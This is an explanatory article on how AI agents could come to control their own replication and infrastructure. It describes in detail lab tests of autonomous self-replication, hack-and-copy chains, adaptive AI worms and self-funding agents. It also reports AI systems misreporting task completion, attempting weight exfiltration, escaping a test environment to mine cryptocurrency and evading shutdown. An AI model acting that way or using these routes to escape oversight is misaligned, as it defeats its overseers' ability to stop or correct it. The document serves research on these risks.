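# Could AI systems come to control their own replication and infrastructure without a decisive takeover?

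## What would it mean for AI systems to control their own replication and infrastructure?

Researchers and regulators use the term "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems keep operating and people can no longer reliably direct or stop them. Most accounts of how this could happen involve one dramatic event, in which a system escapes from the company that built it or a group of systems seizes power from a government. It could also happen gradually. Over some years, AI systems could gain the ability to copy themselves, pay for the computers they run on, and operate the data centres, software and supply chains behind those computers. Each step could look harmless or even welcome at the time. People might end up with as little say as after a coup, without being able to identify when they lost it.

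### What a working copy consists of

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, using examples. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running it to produce output, such as a travel plan or code, is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, meaning processors and time on them. For large models, compute mostly comes from data centres, which house many networked servers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet.

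A model on its own only turns input into output. Developers make it act by building a scaffold, which is a program with prompts and memory files that gives the model a task, passes its output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the results back. A model connected to tools so that it can take many actions to pursue a task is an agent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, similarly distinguishes models from systems. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

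An agent needs more than its weights to run on another machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on tests of AI agents, counts a replica as complete when the agent has reproduced its weights, application code and runtime environment (the operating system and libraries that the code needs) on other machines without human supervision. The weights take up the most space. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 140 gigabytes, and the new machine needs enough fast memory to hold them. The copy also needs electricity, a network connection and a way to pay its running costs.

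An easier way for an AI system to replicate is to copy only the scaffold and have it send requests to the servers where the original model runs. Such a copy is small and quick to set up, but unlike a copy with its own weights, it depends on the developer, who can disable it by cancelling an access key.

### A test for control

Official definitions of loss of control differ mainly on whether people can recover it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), uses nearly the same words. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that there must be no clear path to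 regaining control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which compared such definitions for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the EU wording allows for recovery, while the *International AI Safety Report*'s wording suggests that recovery may be impossible.

Bengio and colleagues slightly revised the threshold for loss of control in 2026, requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on the difference between those two conditions. The difference is important because hardly any software is impossible to stop. Somebody can usually cut the power, so the main question is what else would shut down as a result.

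One practical test, then, is whether people can stop, redirect or replace the system without consequences they would find unacceptable. Redirecting a system means changing what it does and having the change last, and replacing it means getting the same work done by other means. People have lost control only when they can do none of the three on those terms. A hospital, for example, can still control software that it must never switch off, provided that staff can change its settings at once.

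Many websites already run on cloud software that starts new copies of a program when traffic rises and deletes them when it falls, up to a spending limit. This happens without human involvement, but the owner can still lower the limit, rewrite the rules or move to another provider, so the number of copies is a poor measure of control. The software would become a problem if it ignored the limit, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests for something close to this. Its experiments have agents balance the inference load across machines, and a newer scenario adds an automated process that periodically shuts services down to reclaim resources.

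The test for control gives mixed results for a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that takes orders from a criminal. The criminal can redirect it with one command, but the computers' owners mostly do not know that they are part of it, and cleaning the machines one by one may cost more than anyone will spend. If the criminal loses interest or goes to prison, self-spreading code can continue with nobody in charge. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without causing the internet to collapse. Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity and by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and name three degrees: deviation, which is mild and easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage but can still be contained; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and ends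 in extinction. A long-lived nuisance fits none of these well, but it still fails the test for control.

A power grid could depend on balancing software that would take years to replace and couldn't be stopped without causing a blackout. Every part of the software might be there by contract, with no copies, no criminal behind it and no goal of its own. People would then control it only if engineers could still redirect it, and they would lose that ability too if they no longer understood the software well enough to change it safely.

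The test's weak point is the word "people", which could mean the developers or anyone at all. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say control fails when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer their system. By that definition, a stolen model is out of control as soon as it is stolen, even if the thief commands it perfectly. The International AI Safety Reports instead count a system as out of control only if nobody controls it. Both views are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the botnet, so anyone making a claim about control has to specify whose control they mean. What people consider an acceptable loss also changes over time. For example, a town that has never had a blackout will go further to avoid one. This makes the test unsuitable as a fixed legal threshold, but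 it does cover the case in which an off switch exists and nobody dares to use it.

The grid also shows why control differs from alignment, which is whether a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. Uuk and colleagues hold that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and that safeguards may keep an unaligned one under control as well. The first claim is plausible for a system that understands what people want and cooperates with them, but less so for software that does exactly what its developers intended and that the infrastructure around it can no longer operate without.

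### Ability, tendency, permission and ownership

News about self-copying AI often conflates whether a system can copy itself, whether it tends to, whether anyone has allowed it to, and who owns the machines.

An AI system that can copy itself will not necessarily do so unprompted. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people deliberately releasing self-copying agents and agents copying themselves on their own initiative. An agent that spreads across a test network because a researcher told it to has shown that it can, but researchers need a separate experiment to find out whether it would do so without being told.

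A tendency to self-replicate also doesn't imply the ability to do so. Bengio and colleagues report a laboratory study in which researchers presented a model with code and weights as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when given the opportunity. They also report that models of that period could not reliably complete other steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks, so such a system would start to replicate but get stuck at those steps.

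Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's permissions, meaning what it is authorised to do, from its affordances, the resources and opportunities within its reach. An agent that finds an administrator's password in a configuration file has an affordance without permission to use it. It is also common for a system to have permission to do something it can't do. For example, a company may authorise its support agent to start new servers even though the underlying model couldn't get one working.

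The self-scaling cloud service has both ability and permission, but it rents every machine it uses rather than owning any. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that in October 2026 the AI company Anthropic said small models might be months away from copying themselves onto household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Those models would run on hardware that belongs to neither them nor their makers. A company could also own a hall full of servers and leave all the purchasing and maintenance to an AI that has never copied itself. Owners have the legal right to switch their machines off, but that right is of little use if they cannot find the copy or cannot manage without it.

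### Sudden or gradual, active or passive

A decisive event is a single identifiable episode after which humans no longer have control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but this was not a decisive event because people halted it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the incident combined, in a real system, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel warned that halting this incident is no assurance that people could halt more capable systems.

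Accumulation has no such episode. Suppose the grid operator automates one control-room duty a year for twenty years. In any given year, it could easily undo the latest change by retraining two or three people. By the end, the people who could have done the training have retired, so undoing the whole series would mean rebuilding a profession.

Gradual accumulation and a sudden event can also combine. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have acquired, or could acquire, enough access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control once a catalyst occurs. The catalyst may be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Loss of control would then happen as a distinct event, but most of its causes would have accumulated over the preceding years.

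The International AI Safety Reports also distinguish between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they do or making themselves hard to shut down. They may do so because someone designed them to or because training went wrong. Passive loss of control happens when people hand over important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them, either because the decisions are too fast or opaque to check or because people trust the systems so much that they no longer look. The 2025 report connects this with research on automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's recommendation without scrutiny, and with competition, which can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

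Both active and passive loss of control can happen suddenly or gradually. If copies of an AI system evaded shutdown and spread over several years, the loss of control would be active and gradual. A government that handed its air defences to an AI system in the first week of a war, and then could not take them back, would have lost control passively and fast.

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for active loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. Passive loss does not require the harmful propensity, so a test showing that a model is honest and obedient is little evidence about the risk of passive loss. There are few findings about passive loss, mostly because researchers have studied it much less. Bengio and colleagues set it aside in a footnote to their chapter on loss of control, Uuk and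 colleagues leave it out of scope, and Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their taxonomy as too uncertain.

### From takeover stories to slow ones

For a long time, the best-known story was of a single superintelligent system outwitting its makers. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slower alternative in his essay *What failure looks like*, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh later distinguished "accumulative" AI risk from the "decisive" kind. The slow version became more prominent in 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named it in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Grey and Segerie (2025) listed decisive and accumulative systemic risks as separate classes in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter. By October 2026 it had reached general news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. That same month, Skorburg (2026) argued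 in *Will AI Harm Us?* that present agents are too unreliable for an acute takeover for now. He also argued that making them reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around AI, which worried him more than a rebellion.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing research group on AI risk, still holds the older view and expects "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade (*The Problem*, 2024). People can consistently believe in both the slow danger and the fast one.

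### Three routes without a decisive event

**Copies without an owner.** In rogue replication, an AI agent copies itself without any owner's authorisation, and its copies go on to do the same. The agent gets hold of its own weights, or starts from an open-weight model, and sets itself up on machines it has hacked or rented. Each copy then looks for money and compute to make more copies. No single copy has to be powerful. The average number of working copies that one copy produces before somebody shuts it down is called the reproduction number. The population grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. This would be an active loss of control, but it would look more like a botnet than a coup.

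**Operations that people hand over.** A data-centre company might let an agent read its logs, then restart failed servers, then move work between sites, order new capacity and update the software that supervises the agent. Each permission saves money, and the agent can gain control this way without seeking it. Stix and colleagues recommend granting only the permissions that a task requires, but they expect economic and strategic pressure to grant more. The end point resembles the power grid, but it falls well short of self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough physical industry to survive and grow if all humans were gone, because people would still make the chips and repair the cables.

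**Competition can make human decisions matter less.** In the handover just described, one company could change its mind and take the permissions back. Competition can make such a reversal too damaging to choose, even when it remains possible. If firms that let AI systems decide are faster and cheaper, a firm that insists on human judgement loses its customers, and a state that insists on it may fear falling behind its rivals. This is the mechanism behind gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in many small steps. People could keep their shares, their votes and their legal ownership of every data centre, and still find that using these rights changed very little.

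## Can AI systems already copy themselves to new machines?

AI agents can already copy themselves in laboratory tests. In 2026, agents in tests by several research groups broke into machines, installed a model and ran it there, and some of the copies then did the same to other machines. However, the researchers had told the agents to replicate and had set up the machines with known weaknesses and no defences. Such tests are stronger evidence about rogue replication when the agents have to complete more of the necessary steps on their own.

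### The steps of replication

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides autonomous replication into four abilities. An agent must obtain its own weights, which may mean getting them past the developer's security. It must obtain compute or the money to rent it. It must install and run itself on the new machine. Finally, it must keep its access to that machine and stay out of human control for long periods.

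An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights to copy itself, and one that breaks into a server gets compute without paying for it.

The institute identified the four abilities with fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from a failure and works back to the conditions it requires. A model that lacks one of these abilities probably can't replicate, but a model with all four may still fail because small failure rates build up over a sequence of steps. For example, an agent that completes each of eight steps 90% of the time would complete all eight in 43% of attempts.

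Researchers now have good evidence that AI agents can install a model on a new machine. They also have evidence that agents can obtain compute by breaking into weakly protected machines. The evidence that agents can obtain model weights comes mostly from tests using files that anyone could download or that the researchers had placed within reach. Researchers have very little evidence on whether the copies can persist.

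### Tests from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, researchers at METR, an AI evaluation group then called ARC Evals, built four simple agents and gave them twelve tasks related to replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers called the ability they were testing "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term still in use.

A year later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. (The number before the B gives a model's weights in billions.) The Llama model produced a working copy of itself in 50% of trials and the Qwen model in 90%, the range reported in Freiberger's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate*. The agent had to copy the model, install missing software, start a server for the new copy and connect it to a scaffold like its own. The copy had to keep working if someone switched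 off the original. In a follow-up, the Fudan team reached 70% with a model of 32 billion weights. The team gave its agents access to the place where the copy would run, so they didn't have to find a machine or get into one.

The Fudan team concluded that these models had crossed a "red line". Several international statements on AI safety list self-replication as one of a few limits that no AI system should pass, and the team noted that leading AI companies ranked replication without human help among the gravest risks. The team's conclusion is defensible if taken literally, since nobody helped the agent from the time it received the instruction until the copy was running.

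Critics replied that system administrators routinely install open-weight models on machines they already have access to. The agents had not obtained any resources, and they fell short of METR's threshold. In the Fudan team's favour, the agents changed their approach when they met errors, which an ordinary installation script can't do.

The two sides mostly disagreed about which steps count as self-replication. If installation is enough, freely available models met the definition in 2024 with no effect outside the laboratory, so meeting it is a poor warning sign. A definition that requires all four abilities, including long survival, would give hardly any warning. It is more useful to ask which steps an agent can complete, and how often.

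RepliBench was an attempt to measure whether AI systems can copy themselves to new machines. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, and the UK AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on them in simulated environments. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. Its chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) was above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, but in only 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks.

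The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose suitable servers and send cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They had trouble setting up copies that would keep running and getting model weights past realistic security. They failed completely at an identity check that required a selfie and a matching photograph of a made-up identity card. The institute expected models to improve quickly at this check because better image generators came out soon after the tests.

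These scores may overstate or understate how well models could replicate in the real world. Allowing ten attempts is generous for tasks such as identity checks, because a cloud company may block an applicant after one failure. However, some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others said they had finished tasks they had never started, so some of the failures may reflect unwillingness rather than inability. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success on replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

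### Breaking in and copying in one test

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the first test that required an agent to break into a machine and copy a model onto it in a single run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports more than 1,000 experiments. In each one, researchers prompted an agent on one server to break into a second server, copy a model and its scaffold there, and start it, with no human intervention after the prompt.

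The researchers made the target servers easy to break into. Each server ran a small web application with a single deliberate flaw and had no defensive software, and the prompt included the target's address. The researchers tracked eight milestones, from finding the application to getting an answer from the new copy, and counted a run as a success only if it reached the last one.

Open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so the researchers had them copy the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. The results for the first target were as follows.

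| Model | Weights copied | Working copies / runs without a refusal | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 / 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 47 | 0% | 0% |
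| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 / 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 / 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |

Opus's rate of producing a working copy rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, almost entirely because it improved at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but copied the weights across in only 8 and got a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got a working copy in 29. The newer model was mainly better at moving about 119 gigabytes of files and getting unfamiliar software to run. With 36 runs, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be between about 65% and 90%.

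Opus 4.6 left a Qwen model on the target rather than a copy of itself, so the 81% is not a rate of self-replication. If that Qwen model went on to attack another server, it would have only Qwen's abilities, and a Qwen model's own success rate was 19%. Qwen3.6-27B is the better guide to a chain of copies because it replicated its own weights, with a success rate of 33%. It runs on one A100, a data-centre processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and is small enough for the best consumer graphics cards.

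Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability, because a refusal doesn't show that a model can't do the task. But results that exclude refusals would be misleading as a forecast. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of its 124 first-target runs, and refusal rates depended heavily on how the researchers worded the task. Refusals are also a weak safeguard in open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

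### How far a chain of copies gets

A single copy poses little danger, so it matters whether that copy can make another. Palisade tested this with the larger Qwen model by saving the state of a successful copy and setting that copy to attack a new target with a different flaw. The model produced a working copy in 19% of runs at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The decline may reflect differences between the targets as well as any weakness in the copies.

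Each later rate assumes that the hop before it succeeded, so the chance of completing all three hops with one try at each is their product:

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

That is about 0.1%, or one chain in a thousand. If refusals count as failures, the chance falls to about one in 11,000.

Retries greatly increase the chance of completing the chain. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With ten tries at each hop, the three success rates rise to about 88%, 61% and 46%, and the chance of completing the chain rises to about 25%. With twenty tries at each hop, the chance of completing the chain is about 59%. According to the Palisade researchers, one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so ten tries would fit into half a day.

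The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that a failed attempt has no consequences. Either assumption could be wrong, because a model may fail repeatedly for the same reason, and each failure on a real network gives somebody another chance to notice. Still, software can easily retry, so a low success rate on a single attempt is less reassuring than it seems.

Palisade also ran a chain without saved states. The researchers rented four machines from cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single prompt to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the Canadian one. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its weights and scaffold there, and started a new agent with the original prompt. That agent did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next one to the Indian machine. The chain reached all three machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes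 per hop, without human help. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

One successful chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work. If the model had succeeded 33% of the time at every hop, a chain with one try per hop would succeed about once in 27 attempts. The researchers also set up each machine to reach the next one under the same name, so the agents didn't have to search for targets. They expect that search to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, because few servers on the internet are reachable, easy to break into and equipped with suitable processors.

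### A week on a simulated company network

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) reported an experiment in which agents did have to find their own targets, though within a small closed network. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone's help. Ordinary worms carry a fixed list of methods, so installing the right security updates stops them. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm around an open-weight model that could work out a different approach for each machine.

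The researchers released the worm in a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, which included servers, office computers and smaller connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human involvement after the start. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven at most. The worm sometimes changed its own code, so the researchers checked each machine directly instead of relying on the worm's logs.

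Individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. The worm spread as far as it did because several copies worked in parallel and retried machines where others had failed, much as the retry formula would predict. Growth in the number of copies was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the easier machines ran out.

Most of these copies were incomplete. Only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having a processor able to run the model. Copies on the other machines were scaffolds that sent requests to a model elsewhere, so on average at least three-quarters of the copies could not have worked alone. In the main runs, even those five machines used the researchers' shared pool of processors, because the researchers had too few to equip every simulated network. Guan and colleagues therefore tested full copies separately, on machines with their own processors. The worm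 installed the model, started it and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

In early versions, the model constantly made mistakes when installing its software, so the researchers also wrote tools that packaged and launched a copy for it. With these tools, the worm produced a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. A criminal building such a worm could write the same tools, so this help matters mainly if the concern is an agent that sets out to replicate on its own. That agent would have to write the tools itself or do without them.

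Guan and colleagues argue that their prototype's limits do not apply to this kind of threat in general, and that models will get better at writing code. It is reasonable to expect fewer mistakes from better models, but the argument is less convincing for the network, where every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and none had defensive software. A worm that lasts a week under those conditions could run out of targets quickly in a network where most machines are well maintained.

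### Television boxes and other home devices

The Toronto worm and the Palisade agents could run a full copy only on data-centre processors, which few machines have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman asked whether cheap household devices could run one instead. Anthropic's warning about household devices came from this study, which combined several experiments that press reports sometimes treated as one.

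In one experiment, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each, connected them in a local network and divided a model with 26 billion weights among them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. This was not a case of replication, because people set the system up, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese press account of the study.

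At that speed the boxes would produce 0.39 × 86,400 ≈ 33,700 tokens a day, or about 25,000 English words. This would be too slow for a chatbot, but it could be enough for an agent with no deadline. If each action took 300 tokens, the agent could take about 110 actions a day, or fewer if we count the time it needs to read the results.

华尔街见闻 reports that Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of television boxes and cheap routers, had more than two million devices at its peak. In groups of 15, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Zhou and Freeman estimate that these copies would produce 80,000 tokens a second in total, about as much as 40 H100 data-centre processors. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the total would be closer to 52,000. Boxes in different homes would also have to exchange data over the internet, which is slower than the local network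 used in the test. Either total is tiny next to the output of a commercial data centre, but nobody could switch off all the copies from one place.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, to install and run another small model, Llama3.1-8B, on unfamiliar hardware ranging from hobbyist circuit boards to Macs and gaming computers. It managed this on 8 of 9 hardware types (89%), but it succeeded in a smaller share of its attempts. In a related test on unfamiliar devices, it succeeded 45% of the time at first.

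The success rate then rose to between 61% and 84% when each new agent received the notes of earlier agents, including their error messages and failed approaches. The researchers never retrained the model. Letting the small model ask a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice made no difference, apparently because the small model couldn't identify what to ask. Such notes would be useful to a spreading population of agents, since each new device could add to the information available to later copies.

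The third experiment tested the whole sequence. The researchers set up eight Android devices, emulated in software, on an isolated network. An agent running on GLM-5.2, a stronger open model, had to find the devices, gain access to them, install a model and start the next generation of agents. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The model it installed was again the smaller Llama3.1-8B, so GLM-5.2 did not copy itself.

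The researchers had left the devices open to anyone on the network. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that they therefore describe the result as an upper bound, and quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters also reported that the researchers had removed some security steps from the tests. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can repeat the installation from device to device, but almost none about whether an agent could get into the devices in people's homes.

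Models small enough for cheap devices are also still unreliable. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Smaller models do even worse. Saxton ran a model with one billion weights on an inexpensive computer that controls home lights, and gave the model three rules and a list of three permitted devices. The model followed the rules but then tried to turn on a garage light that didn't exist.

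Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. They think small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after, but expect them to be slow, taking days to double in number. The forecast is based on the simplified test, which leaves out the security steps, so it could be too early for homes even if it is right about the test.

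### Defences, motives and survival

These tests had no firewalls, limits on repeated requests or software that detects intruders, all of which are common on real servers. Palisade's targets also stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. An agent that succeeds 33% of the time on such targets might succeed close to 0% of the time on an ordinary company server.

However, a replicating agent doesn't have to beat ordinary defences, because it can look for the worst-protected machines. The Kimwolf botnet is evidence that millions of these exist. But the easiest machines to enter tend to be cheap devices that can barely run a model, while servers with powerful processors are expensive, so their owners have good reason to guard them. The Toronto worm got around this by putting lightweight copies on weak machines and having them send queries to a model on a strong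 one, which left the weak machines dependent on the few strong ones. Smaller and better models would ease the problem, as would more processors suited to AI in ordinary computers.

Other studies have looked at whether agents replicate without instructions, and their results depend on the situation the researchers created. Palisade's review of earlier work cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after its developers trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. In another study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when managing servers under pressure. The UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, although the models' ability to replicate rose sharply.

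These findings are compatible. Current models seem to have no consistent tendency to copy themselves, but some will try when copying serves another goal they have at the time. A person who wants a self-spreading agent can also give a model the goal of spreading in a single prompt, as the Palisade researchers did.

Persistence is the least tested of the four abilities. The longest of these experiments, in Toronto, lasted seven days, and the Palisade researchers ended their chain after less than three hours. Over several months, owners would restart machines, install updates, replace old hardware and investigate slow connections or high electricity bills. Cloud companies would close accounts that nobody paid for. Whether a population of copies could survive this depends on its reproduction number, and no published test has run long enough to measure that in the real world.

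## Could copies without an owner pay for themselves and keep spreading?

A population of ownerless copies would have to replace the ones that people shut down, and pay for any computers and services it couldn't steal. No one has documented an AI agent covering its own costs for long without a human sponsor. Copies on hijacked machines cost much less to run, so their continued spread depends less on income and more on how long each one survives before somebody removes it.

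### From one copy to a population

In 2024, METR published a threat model for rogue replication, describing how a population of AI copies could start, earn money, acquire compute, avoid shutdown and grow. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), METR's report on its first tests, defines the underlying ability as the extent to which an AI system can make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use money or other resources to get more computing power.

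A population could start when a developer's weights leak, when somebody releases an agent on purpose, or when an agent with an ordinary job keeps running after the job ends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes the last case, in which an agent copies itself, secures compute and evades shutdown until it has become a "self-sustaining population that outlives the task".

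The copies would then rent servers or break into them, and spread across several companies and countries to avoid shutdown. Closing one account would remove only the copies that depend on it, and nobody would have a complete list of the rest.

Some of this has become easier since METR wrote its definition. METR did not require an agent to steal its own weights, because it wanted to judge the danger if the weights had already leaked. Open-weight models have since made leaks less important. Agents also have less need to buy compute now that they can break into weakly protected machines and may soon be able to run on cheap household devices. The difficulty of earning money and staying hidden has changed much less.

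### Agents that pay their own bills

An agent could also spread by renting machines rather than hacking them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this possibility. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and that acts online without ongoing human participation.

Such an agent has four properties. Operational independence means it works without a person overseeing it in real time. Resource autonomy means it can get, manage and spend enough money to keep running without a fixed sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between providers, so no single company can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its methods when conditions change.

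Qu and colleagues propose three mechanisms for building such an agent. In the first, economic self-sustainment, the agent sells something online and receives payment in a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever holds the wallet's cryptographic key controls the money, so the agent doesn't need a bank or an identity document. It uses the balance to pay for inference, servers and tools, and keeps a reserve for weeks when it earns too little.

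The second mechanism is distributed persistence. When its balance passes a set amount, the agent rents another server, transfers its code, keys and memory there, and starts a copy that can earn and replicate. The third is adaptive self-modification. The agent repeatedly tracks its profits, failures and account bans, proposes a change to its code or strategy, tests it, and reverses it if results get worse.

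Qu and colleagues expect agents to acquire these abilities in stages, and each stage removes one way of stopping them. While a sponsor pays for everything, the sponsor can cancel the agent's accounts. An agent that funds itself but runs on one server, however much money it has, still stops when the hosting company switches that server off. Once the agent can replace lost servers, people have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. An agent that can also adapt may find ways to avoid removal.

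A self-sovereign agent doesn't have to be rogue, at least at first. Qu and colleagues assume that it pursues a goal set by its developer, such as making money, and doesn't rewrite that goal. In the arrangements they describe for the profits, each copy could keep its own wallet, all copies could share one that the developer can empty, or each copy could pay the developer a share of its surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first. If they are right, somebody will profit from most early agents, and a shared wallet would give that person a way to stop them. The agents would become ownerless later, if the developer lost the keys, lost interest or died.

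### What agents have earned

The earnings on record are small or hard to interpret. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. They also mention a model that, according to its maker, costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. Running that model around the clock would cost $168 a week, leaving $32 of the agent's earnings for everything else. If the agent ran on a data-centre processor at $2 an hour, the top of the price range for the processor that Qwen3.6-27B needs, it would lose $136 a week.

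This comparison combines one person's income with another company's costs, so it gives only a rough idea of how slowly an honest agent might multiply. At a surplus of $32 a week, saving the $168 to cover a second copy's first week would take more than five weeks, assuming nothing went wrong and readers wanted another 2,000 posts.

Freelance work pays better per job, but agents have often failed to finish it. The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of real freelance projects such as animation, game development and architectural design, measured how often agents delivered work of professional quality. Qu and colleagues report a success rate of 2.5% for a leading agent. If clients pay only for successful work, an agent with that rate has to spend less than one-fortieth of the fee on each attempt to make a profit, or less than $10 on a $400 job. Models have improved considerably since then,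 and an agent with a 20% success rate would break even on the same job at $80 per attempt.

The largest sums have come from cryptocurrency. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and wallet, became so famous that a BBC headline called it a crypto millionaire. It probably earned far more than it cost to run. However, Qu and colleagues count it as only a partial case of self-sovereignty, and note that most such agents rely on issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose value comes mainly from online attention. A famous chatbot can earn money this way because it is unusual, and it would lose that advantage if there were a thousand copies of it.

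In 2025, Anthropic had Claude manage an automated shop in its office for about a month. Such a trial can test whether a model makes sensible business decisions, but not whether it could survive alone, because Anthropic provided the premises and the model. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining turns computing time into money without the need for customers, but this agent was using computing time that somebody else had paid for.

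None of these agents has covered all its costs over a long period without a sponsor, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists. They also point out that no benchmark measures revenue and running costs together. An agent can score well on tasks while spending more on failed attempts than it earns from successful ones.

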